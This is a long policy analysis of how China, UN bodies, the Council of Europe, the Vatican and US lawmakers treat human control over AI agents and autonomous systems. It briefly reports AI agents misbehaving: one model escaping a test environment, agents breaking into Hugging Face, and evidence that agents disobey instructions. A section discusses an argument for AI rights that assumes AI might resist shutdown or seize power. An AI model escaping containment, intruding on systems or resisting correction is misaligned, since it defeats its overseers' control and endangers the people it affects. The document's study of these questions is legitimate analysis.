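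The rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, regulate the design of chatbots and companions that imitate a human personality and engage people emotionally. The December 2025 draft barred providers from designing them to replace users' social contact, control their psychology or foster dependence. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, an easy way to leave, and a human employee to take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide.

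That last duty does make human control mandatory, but only for one kind of conversation. The other rules target manipulation. They clearly cover a companion app that cannot act in the world, but probably not an agent that pays invoices in a neutral tone. The bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act work in much the same way.

Enforcement has so far focused on content. Mills reports that the cyberspace administration penalised apps in 2026, including the video editor Jianying, for breaking the labelling rules. China has no general AI statute, but a foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that the government was speeding up research into one.

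### How officials want to govern agents

The most relevant text is the joint Opinions on AI agents, which the cyberspace administration, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry issued in May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) contains a translation. In an official question-and-answer session (translated by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics), the regulator said that agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions create a risk of unauthorised actions and "behavioral loss-of-control". This is the fourth sense of kekong, and the regulator links it directly to autonomy.

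The Opinions divide an agent's decisions into those that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those that the agent may make alone. Users must know about the autonomous decisions and have the final say over them, and the agent must not exceed its authority. This scheme is more useful than Article 14's list of abilities because it starts from the decisions themselves. Officials have not yet specified which decisions belong in each group, but putting every payment and every deletion in the first two would limit autonomy considerably.

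In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide which uses of agents to permit and may require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, companies will mostly assess themselves. The Opinions mainly set out work for ministries, and a company could not easily violate most of their provisions. Some press coverage makes them sound stricter. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes rules that require developers to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, but the translated text lists these abilities under research and development, as a goal for new security tools.

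The Opinions do not prevent the company from training the test system, an agent that works unattended from Friday evening to Monday morning. The company could sell it for office work after a self-assessment, although an agent that moves money might count as a financial product and need more scrutiny. The customer could authorise the whole weekend's work in advance and still have the ultimate say on Monday, but some of the payments would be irreversible by then. Whether that is enough depends on how officials classify the agent's decisions.

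China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which may define "controllable" more strictly. Brian Tse, head of the AI safety group Concordia AI, told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

On the day of Xi's speech, the cyberspace administration also proposed an international initiative on AI agents. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026) reports that it would set common standards for trust and interoperability between agents from different countries, along with data protection and safety measures. MLex's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for trusted, interoperable AI agents* (2026) mentions safety governance throughout an agent's life cycle and a role for open-source communities. The initiative is not binding, and if other countries joined, its main effect would be to let agents operate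 more widely.

### Targets for adoption

The Chinese government is unlikely to want only tool AI, since it has set adoption targets that include agents. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the founding document of AI Plus, calls for a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030 for "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents". These targets also count devices such as AI phones and connected cars, so China could meet them with fairly few autonomous agents. Still, the State Council wants agents in software, finance, law, transport and trade, and in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill.

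The May 2026 Opinions serve the same goal. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* cites a Caixin magazine analysis that treats them as a supporting document for the 70% target. The Opinions name 19 kinds of use in science, industry, consumption, welfare and social governance, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

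The older sense of kekong also appears here. The Opinions favour domestic operating systems and open-source chips. About two weeks before they appeared, an investment review body blocked the foreign purchase of Manus, a company that makes a general-purpose agent, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. The state plainly cares who controls Manus, but it did not object to the company making a general-purpose product.

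Chinese leaders have not discouraged work on AGI either. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing general AI while guarding against its risks. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said AGI is his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a starting point toward superintelligence. A tool-only law would forbid companies from pursuing these goals or require them to get a regulator's permission.

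### Models that nobody can recall

Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Anyone can download such a model, modify it and run it on their own machines. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can't withdraw those copies, and a one-click stop in the original product won't shut them down. An open-weight model therefore can't have the irremovable kill switch that Aguirre requires of highly autonomous, general and capable systems.

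According to Sheehan and Singer, Framework 2.0 contains the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, including the danger that criminals will use them to train malicious models. It proposes better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others, a remedy Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Chinese developers reply that openness helps defenders, who can inspect and adapt a model. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform investigated with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, because more restricted American models proved less useful for the task. This is a good argument about cybersecurity, but it doesn't change the fact that no one can stop a model after its weights are released.

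In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed the first serious restriction, which would add 23 AI technologies, including language models and agents, to the list of controlled exports. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft covers core technology, including weights, for models that have at least 2 trillion parameters and were trained on "important data", or that rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and safety. A ministry spokesperson said the controls would help ensure that AI "remains under human control".

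The draft selects models by size and rank, as a capability limit would, but it restricts only their transfer abroad. Alibaba announced in September that it would develop models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, and the draft would not stop it from building or selling them in China. Open-source technology already in the public domain is exempt, and other open-source exports may qualify for automatic licences.

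Human control may also be only part of the motive. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the list as a collection of technologies that give China leverage over other countries. Until now, these were mostly methods for processing rare earths and making magnets and batteries. A requirement that exporters register any transfer of the listed technologies in advance took effect immediately, and ChinaTalk thinks Beijing is gathering data before it decides what to license. Officials justify the policy in the fourth sense of kekong, but it would also secure national control over a valuable technology.

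### Real concern or diplomatic positioning?

Some observers think Beijing has become seriously worried. Xi's warnings began before the Shanghai conference, and not all of them were meant for foreigners. On 8 July he told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interprets this as a shift from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, in the same forum as Arcesati, notes that leaders used to put AI safety at the end of their remarks, if they mentioned it at all. She attributes the change to the progress of Chinese models, which used to lag too far behind for catastrophic risks to seem pressing.

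Sheehan and Singer similarly conclude that Framework 2.0 is mainly a plan for the Chinese bureaucracy. Its publishers released an English translation, as a diplomatic document would need, but did so at a domestic cybersecurity event. A week later, at the UN General Assembly, China instead promoted an initiative to spread AI through the economy. The first framework had also led to standards that Chinese companies must follow. Sheehan and Singer add that China still gives development more weight than risk.

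The most hopeful account is *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, which Karnofsky criticised in 2012 under an earlier name, wants governments to cooperate against superintelligence. The memo collects statements by Chinese leaders and scientists, including Xi's sentence on loss of control, but leaves out his support for open source in the same speech. Some of its strongest quotations come from academics such as Yi Zeng, who signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause in AI development. Geopolitechs doubts that such academics currently have much influence on policy.

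Other observers see a campaign for influence. Xi used the conference to celebrate a new World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, and to offer developing countries 5,000 training places. *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) describes "open source" and "inclusive AI" as Beijing's argument for its own vision of global governance. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China thinks open models give China a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology. A reputation for caution would help China do so, particularly with governments that distrust American companies.

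Positioning explains the choice of audience and timing in Shanghai better than it explains the new concern, since Xi also raised the danger at a closed Politburo meeting and before Chinese scientists. A more important disagreement is about what Beijing fears. Arcesati finds it unclear whether the leaders worry about alignment, the problem of giving AI goals compatible with what people want. An essay published in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech suggested a broader idea of human control, one that includes preserving people's own judgement and power.

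According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts consider Western scenarios of runaway agents overstated because the scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions. These experts argue that, in practice, people can restrict an agent's computing power, credit and access, or switch it off. This is a reasonable alternative to limiting the agent itself, as long as the restrictions hold. In August 2026, Moonshot's Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's cyberspace administration, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape such environments and attack real systems.

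The mandatory agent standard will be a better guide to official thinking than another speech. If it requires agents to wait for a person's approval before they take irreversible actions, China will have a binding limit on autonomy that the EU lacks. If it requires only logs, warnings and a stop button, "controllable" will mean roughly what "human oversight" means in Article 14 of the EU AI Act.

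## What have the United Nations and other international bodies declared?

Almost every government has endorsed human oversight of AI in at least one international text, and these texts sometimes go further than national law. UNESCO's members have agreed that a person should make the final decision when its effects would be hard to reverse, and the Holy See teaches that people should use AI only as a tool. But few of these texts oblige a government to do anything, and several also urge countries to adopt AI faster.

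### What a government commits itself to

A treaty legally binds a state only once the state has ratified it and the treaty has entered into force. A General Assembly resolution on a subject like AI expresses the political will of the states that support it. A UNESCO recommendation is slightly more demanding, because member states must submit it to their national authorities within a year and later report on what they have done. A speech by the UN Secretary-General is not binding.

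| Text | Year | Kind | What a government takes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | 2024 | Treaty | Legal duties, after ratification and entry into force |
| General Assembly resolution 78/265 | 2024 | Resolution adopted by states | Political support |
| Global Digital Compact | 2024 | Annex to a General Assembly resolution | Political commitments, with a review planned for the Assembly session that opens in 2027 |
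| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | 2021 | Agency recommendation | A duty to consider the text and report on progress |
| Bletchley Declaration | 2023 | Summit declaration | A political promise to cooperate |
| Secretary-General's statements | 2023–2026 | Speeches by an official | Nothing |

These texts are all addressed to governments. In the test case, an agent works alone from Friday evening to Monday morning, and the texts would affect the company behind it only if the company's government turned them into domestic law.

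### UNESCO and the General Assembly

UNESCO is the UN's agency for education, science and culture. In its 2021 Recommendation, member states accept that people may hand control to AI in limited contexts because it works better, but state that "an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". They also agree that AI systems should not have legal personality. If software were a legal person, a company might argue that the software, not the company, owed compensation for damage the software caused. The European Parliament had suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons", an approach UNESCO's members rejected.

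These rules concern accountability, so a company can satisfy them however autonomous its agent is, as long as somebody answers for what the agent does. Under a stricter passage, "final human determination should apply" where a decision is irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death. The test system sends payments that a bank may be unable to recall, so read literally, the passage would require it to wait for a person's decision before each one. Article 14 of the EU AI Act probably doesn't impose that limit. But the passage uses "should" rather than "must", and UNESCO does not define "hard to reverse".

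In March 2024, the General Assembly adopted without a vote resolution 78/265, "Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development", which the United States had drafted. It covers only civilian AI. It encourages "promoting human oversight", such as by reviewing automated decisions, offering human alternatives to them and providing redress for people they harm. The firmest clause calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. Much of the rest is about spreading the technology. A Chinese resolution that July dealt with helping developing countries build AI capacity.

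In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments promised to promote "robust human oversight" of AI and to widen access to digital technology. China cites the Compact in *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), where it names controllability as a goal and asks public bodies to lead in deploying AI in health care, education and transport.

Governments have reasons for putting both aims in one text. According to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), many developing countries lack computing power, data and trained staff, and depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or adapt. For them, too little AI is a more immediate problem than losing control of it. A tool-only rule wouldn't necessarily conflict with their interests, since it would permit the medical and farming tools they most want, but no UN resolution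 contains such a compromise.

### The Secretary-General and the Security Council

The Security Council is the one UN body that can impose legal duties on every member state, but it has so far used its meetings on AI for debate. At the first, in July 2023, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. His statement, like the stop button provision in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, does not specify how independently a system may act before someone presses the button.

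Secretary-General António Guterres went further at the same meeting and welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI. He mentioned three possible models: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets aviation standards; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research. Aguirre also uses the International Atomic Energy Agency as his model for an agency to enforce compute caps.

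Guterres told the Council in September 2025 that humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm and that people must keep authority over decisions of life and death. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, told the same meeting that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The Council returned to the subject in September 2026. The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, can each veto a binding resolution.

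Guterres's statements are close to the advocates' position on urgency, but he has not proposed that governments permit only tool AI. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* reports that, at the launch of a scientific report in July 2026, he told governments "do not wait" and warned that the further AI advances without shared rules, the less say they and their people will have. His term ends on 31 December 2026.

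### A panel that advises and a forum that talks

Member states chose the least powerful of Guterres's three models. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts, whose reports must be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members when the Assembly approved them in February 2026.

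The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. It warns chiefly that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions and growing evidence that some already do not, according to dpa-AFX. It also finds a lack of reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous systems. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* puts this slightly less strongly, as "few methods".

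An advocate of tool AI could argue from those findings that if nobody can reliably control highly autonomous systems, a cautious government might decide not to allow them. The panel also describes a dilemma in which policymakers need evidence, but by the time it is clear, it may be too late to act on it. That supports acting early. One of the two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio, has proposed AI that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. But under its mandate, the panel cannot recommend his design or any other, and its members would probably disagree about his.

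The panel's evidence on existing rules should worry defenders of soft law. WAM reports that the panel counts more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines, which are fragmented, inconsistent and rarely tested to see whether they work. According to The Standard, most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models.

The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It brought together governments, companies, academics and civil society groups, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). The General Assembly designed the Dialogue to end with a summary by its co-chairs. States do not negotiate that summary line by line, so it cannot commit them to anything, and a government that disliked a passage on autonomy could ignore it. The next Dialogue is due in New York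 in May 2027, after the panel's first full report.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the first binding international treaty on AI and opened it for signature in September 2024. The United Kingdom, the United States, Israel and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland were among those that signed later. The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. No signatory had ratified it a year after it opened.

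States that ratify the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence must keep activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 8 requires "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risk. Governments must apply the treaty to their own use of AI, but each can choose whether to apply the same obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". The treaty does not cover national defence, and it largely exempts national security and research.

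Article 16 requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It does not require a party to impose either. A state could cite the clause when banning emotion recognition in schools. The clause would be harder to cite against a capable AI agent for office work as such, because it refers to uses of AI rather than kinds of system.

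### The Holy See's teaching on tools

*Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, is closer in wording to the tool-AI literature than any UN text. It says that people should use AI "only as a tool to complement human intelligence", without replacing its richness. The word "only" makes this sound like a tool-only rule.

The Vatican departments base this teaching on theology. They argue that human intelligence belongs to a whole person, with a body, relationships and a capacity for truth, while a machine merely performs tasks. By this argument, even a superintelligent agent would be a tool, because it would not be a person. The teaching therefore concerns how people should regard and use AI and sets no limit on what engineers may build. The note's discussion of weapons does include researchers' fears of an existential risk.

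The Vatican has also enacted a law on AI. The decree, in force since January 2025, bans several uses of AI within Vatican City, including discriminatory and manipulative ones, and reserves court judgments for judges. Like those in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, its bans depend on purpose and effect. Vatican City has no AI industry, so the decree matters mainly as an example to others.

Pope Leo XIV, elected in May 2025, has made AI a central theme. In his message for World Communications Day, published in January 2026, he expressed concern about machines that imitate human faces, voices and friendship, and about people who let those machines think for them. These concerns support rules on chatbots, such as China's rules on human-like services, more directly than they support a limit on autonomous agents.

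### Do any of these texts limit autonomy or generality?

None of these bodies has declared a tool-AI principle, though several mention the two properties. The Council of Europe's treaty and the EU AI Act both define AI systems as varying in their autonomy. Both took that language from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definition many governments have copied. In the OECD's principles, revised in 2024, governments agree that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that behaves in undesired ways.

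The Bletchley Declaration puts more emphasis on generality. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, issued it at a British summit in November 2023. It attributes the greatest dangers, including the "unintended issues of control" that the EU AI Act also names, to "highly capable general-purpose AI models". It thus treats two of Aguirre's three properties together as a source of risk. The governments planned to study the risks together and develop national policies, but they did not propose any limit on the models' capability.

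Six months later in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, went further. They agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it was able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance by copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval. This is the clearest statement about dangerous autonomy that a large group of governments has made. The ministers intended to work out thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe unless mitigated, so better safeguards could be enough, as under the EU's code of practice.

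The Seoul wording about evading oversight comes from AI safety research. UNESCO's language about responsibility belongs to an older tradition of human rights and bioethics. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, "human control" refers more narrowly to control over the use of force.

### The US-China dialogue

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which match closely except in their name for the technology. Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while Beijing called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

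President Trump calls all AI "super intelligence", so the American title doesn't mean the two governments are discussing machines far more capable than people. He wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. Beijing replied only that it respects the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

China's commerce ministry counts a September session, held during trade negotiations, as the first US-China dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

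Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate so that AI always remains under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

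Bessent described the scope of the understanding between Trump and Xi in two ways. He first referred to "any military decisions", then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An army could follow the second version while leaving thousands of smaller decisions to software. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, so for now it rests on an official's account of a conversation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance.

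The September agreement set the next exchange for November, and Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. In early December, there was still no confirmation that it had taken place that day. A few days before the planned date, Abiri (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, suggested that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would move the talks from incidents to conditions on the product, the starting point of the tool-only programme.

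The incident channel is less ambitious but could have more practical effect. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that a likely trigger for a warning would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He said each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

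A duty to report does not restrict any system, but it would give governments information about how often people lose control of agents. The European Commission still lacked that information in November.

### Do declarations lead to binding rules?

Supporters of declarations can point to space law. In 1963 the General Assembly declared that no country could claim the Moon or any other part of outer space as its territory. The declaration was not binding, but four years later states turned most of it into the Outer Space Treaty. On this view, once governments have agreed on principles and become used to defending them in public, they find it easier to accept a treaty in much the same words.

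Something similar has happened with AI on a small scale. The EU joined in a shared phrase about control at Bletchley, and less than two years later it had a code of practice that sets out how developers should assess the danger. China's guidance on AI safety led to mandatory labelling standards.

Human cloning is the less encouraging precedent. France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, when nearly every government opposed the practice. Negotiations failed because states could not agree whether to ban cloning for medical research as well. In 2005 the General Assembly settled for a declaration against all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Governments on opposite sides could interpret that phrase differently, but 34 still voted against the declaration, and no treaty has followed.

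The AI texts look more like the cloning declaration. China and the United States can both endorse "human control" because China may mean state control or domestic chips, while the United States may mean a general operating the system. Agreement has become harder as the wording has become more exact. China did not join the Seoul statement, and signatories were slow to ratify the Council of Europe's treaty even though it lets them decide how to treat companies. In September 2025 Maria Ressa, the journalist who now co-chairs the UN panel with Bengio, presented an appeal by more than 200 public figures for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026, but governments have not agreed on any.

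The declarations are useful even though they are vague. Reformers can quote them against a government that has signed, and a vague phrase can be defined later, as "loss of control" was in Europe. But the space treaty required little sacrifice from its parties, because neither superpower expected to own the Moon soon and each wanted to stop the other from trying. A ban on highly capable autonomous agents would require the United States and China to give up something both are spending heavily to build. VOA reports that Trump has declared his country's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

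## Which decisions and roles are closed to machines by law?

Diplomats rarely agree on anything stronger than human oversight, but some national and state lawmakers have reserved particular decisions for a person. The most binding of these rules are American state laws, which carry penalties and cover everyday matters such as medical insurance and therapy. The better-known rules on nuclear weapons and "killer robots" are mostly policies and declarations.

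### Insurers, employers and therapists

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, governs how health insurers use software to review requests for treatment. An AI, algorithm or other software tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A health plan that wilfully breaks the rule commits a crime.

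Insurers can still use AI heavily. Software can gather records, compare them with clinical guidelines, flag doubtful requests and draft a recommendation. It can probably also approve requests, since approval isn't on the list of forbidden acts. A strict reader could argue, however, that an approval is also a determination of medical necessity.

Requiring only a human signature would achieve little here. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna, using software, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A doctor had formally made every one of those decisions. California's law is better than a signature rule because it lists what the clinician must consider, but it sets no minimum time for the review.

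In September 2026 California also enacted a law against firing workers by AI alone. A year earlier Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have forbidden employers to "rely solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, and required them to notify workers about many other uses of such systems.

A ban on AI-only firing still lets an employer use software to monitor staff, score their productivity and recommend whom to dismiss, as long as a person takes part in the decision. It is hard to determine how much that person must do. In the SCHUFA case, the EU Court of Justice treated heavy reliance on a score as an automated decision, but American courts don't have to follow that ruling, and a Californian judge might be satisfied by a manager who confirms every recommendation.

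A 2025 Illinois act on psychological services restricts AI's role in therapy as well as the decisions it can make. A licensed therapist "may not allow" AI to make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect their emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Companies may not offer therapy through AI without a licensed professional, and the state's licensing department can impose fines of up to $10,000 for each violation.

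Therapists in Illinois can still use AI for appointments, billing and client records, though they need the client's written consent if the software works from a recorded or transcribed session. Self-help material, peer support and religious counselling are exempt. The ban on therapeutic conversation covers even a simple chatbot that has no goals and can do nothing but talk. Such a chatbot is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, so a supporter of tool AI would have no reason to ban it for being autonomous. Illinois bans it because practising therapy requires a licence.

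### AI as a legal person

A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies are legal persons, but a few American states have denied that status to AI. Idaho's 2022 statute provides that AI "shall not be granted personhood". North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 act prohibits government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood in AI.

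These laws fully bind state authorities, but fear of powerful AI was probably a minor motive for them. Idaho's statute also covers animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", while Utah's includes plants, weather, bodies of water and astronomical objects. Campaigners elsewhere had been seeking legal rights for rivers and lakes, and legislators who opposed this added AI to the list of things that could not have such rights.

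Later bills focus on AI. One introduced in Ohio in September 2025 would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and prevent them from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors. Legislators in Missouri proposed a similar act that year. The clause on directors would close a possible loophole. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a program could control a legal person without being one if someone set up a limited liability company whose founding agreement commits it to do whatever the program decides.

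An AI system without legal personhood can still do business for someone else. Almost every American state, including Idaho and Utah, has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law. Under the act, two programs can form a valid contract even if no human was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. The contract binds the people or companies that use the programs.

#### Would some rights for AI make people safer?

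*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein, makes the main safety argument for giving AI some rights. It considers AI systems that are capable enough to be dangerous and whose goals conflict with people's. Under present law, such a system is property. Its owner can switch it off or retrain it, and it can't keep anything it earns, so it has little to lose by resisting. People can foresee this, which gives them a reason to strike first.

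Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side gets 3 points if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4 and leaves the victim with 0. Each side gets one more point by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1 point each, although both could have had 3.

Salib and Goldstein would change these incentives by giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. People and AI systems could then trade repeatedly in small steps, and an attacker would lose all future trade. With the illustrative numbers, if one attack ends cooperation for good, peace is the better choice as long as each round has at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. Salib and Goldstein think a bare right not to be switched off would be less stable because people would gain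 little by respecting it, whereas both parties to a contract gain from it and so want courts to enforce it. An AI that owned property could also lose it if it harmed anyone.

One reply is that this calculation assumes neither side can win outright. The system people most fear is one that could seize everything it wanted and would no longer need to trade. Before it reached that point, its property rights would let it buy computing power and hire people, which could help it win. Contract rights might therefore keep the peace for a while but make a later conflict more dangerous.

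Giving AI legal personality could also weaken accountability, which is why UNESCO rejected it. A company could assign its riskiest work to a legally separate AI that owned almost nothing.

Supporters of tool AI can also avoid the dilemma, since it arises only if companies build machines with their own goals. Salib and Goldstein could answer that companies are already building goal-directed agents and that no law stops them. This makes contract rights worth considering in case prevention fails. But the argument gives little reason to grant rights to the test system, which takes its goal from its buyer and would have nothing of its own to bargain for unless it had acquired other goals in training.

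### Weaker verbs for weapons

The military texts protect human control over far more consequential decisions, but none is as strict as California's insurance law. The table ranks them roughly by how binding they are.

| Text | Operative words | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, 2012, revised 2023 | Weapons "will be designed to allow" human judgment | Orders to defence staff, which the department can change |
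| US defence act for fiscal 2025 | AI "should not compromise" the principle of human action | Statutory policy without a penalty |
| Weapons convention review conference, November 2026 | Experts are to "elaborate" an instrument | A mandate for talks |
| General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | "Demanded" that human control "is maintained" | Political |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | "Affirmed the need to maintain" human control | A statement by two leaders |

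The firmest verb, "demanded", comes from a body that cannot enforce it. Congress can make enforceable law, but it chose "should".

### The decision to use nuclear weapons

Congress set out its policy in section 1638 of the annual defence act, which President Biden signed in December 2024. Under that policy, AI should not compromise the functioning of weapon systems, the validation of messages from command authorities, or the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons (AGORA, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*).

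"Positive" is an old idea in nuclear command. In the late 1950s, American bombers on alert flew towards the Soviet Union and turned back unless they received an order to continue, so a radio failure could not start a war. Applied to AI, the principle means that a person must act before a weapon is used. This is stricter than Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which generally lets a system proceed as long as people can stop it.

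However, the section creates no offence and no right to sue, and it leaves AI a large role before the decision. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* says the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. An AI could therefore warn the president of incoming missiles when he might have only minutes to respond. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. A human decision protects people only if the person has the time and independent information to doubt the machine.

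Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in October 2026 that the room for human judgement is shrinking, including for nuclear weapons. According to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026), he attributed this to the gradual spread of AI through early warning, intelligence and reconnaissance, which makes it hard to tell when people are losing control.

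Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, says it worked with the House and Senate armed services committees and helped develop key aspects of section 1638. This is unusually direct evidence that AI advocates influenced a statute. But the policy protects one decision and doesn't restrict autonomous AI in general. The Defense Department had already promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions.

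Some senators want to turn the policy into a legal prohibition. A bill summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence* would forbid the Defense Department to use AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also direct the department to adopt AI aggressively for most other purposes.

#### Votes and statements

In 2025, the General Assembly adopted a new resolution on AI in nuclear command, demanding that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until they eliminate nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea.

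Three of those governments, the United States, Britain and France, had already committed themselves to human control, so it would be wrong to conclude that the group wants machines to launch its missiles. One likely difficulty is that the resolution covers the whole command system, whereas American policy reserves certain actions for humans and leaves room for AI in much of the rest. The resolution also refers to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, which these states tend to resist.

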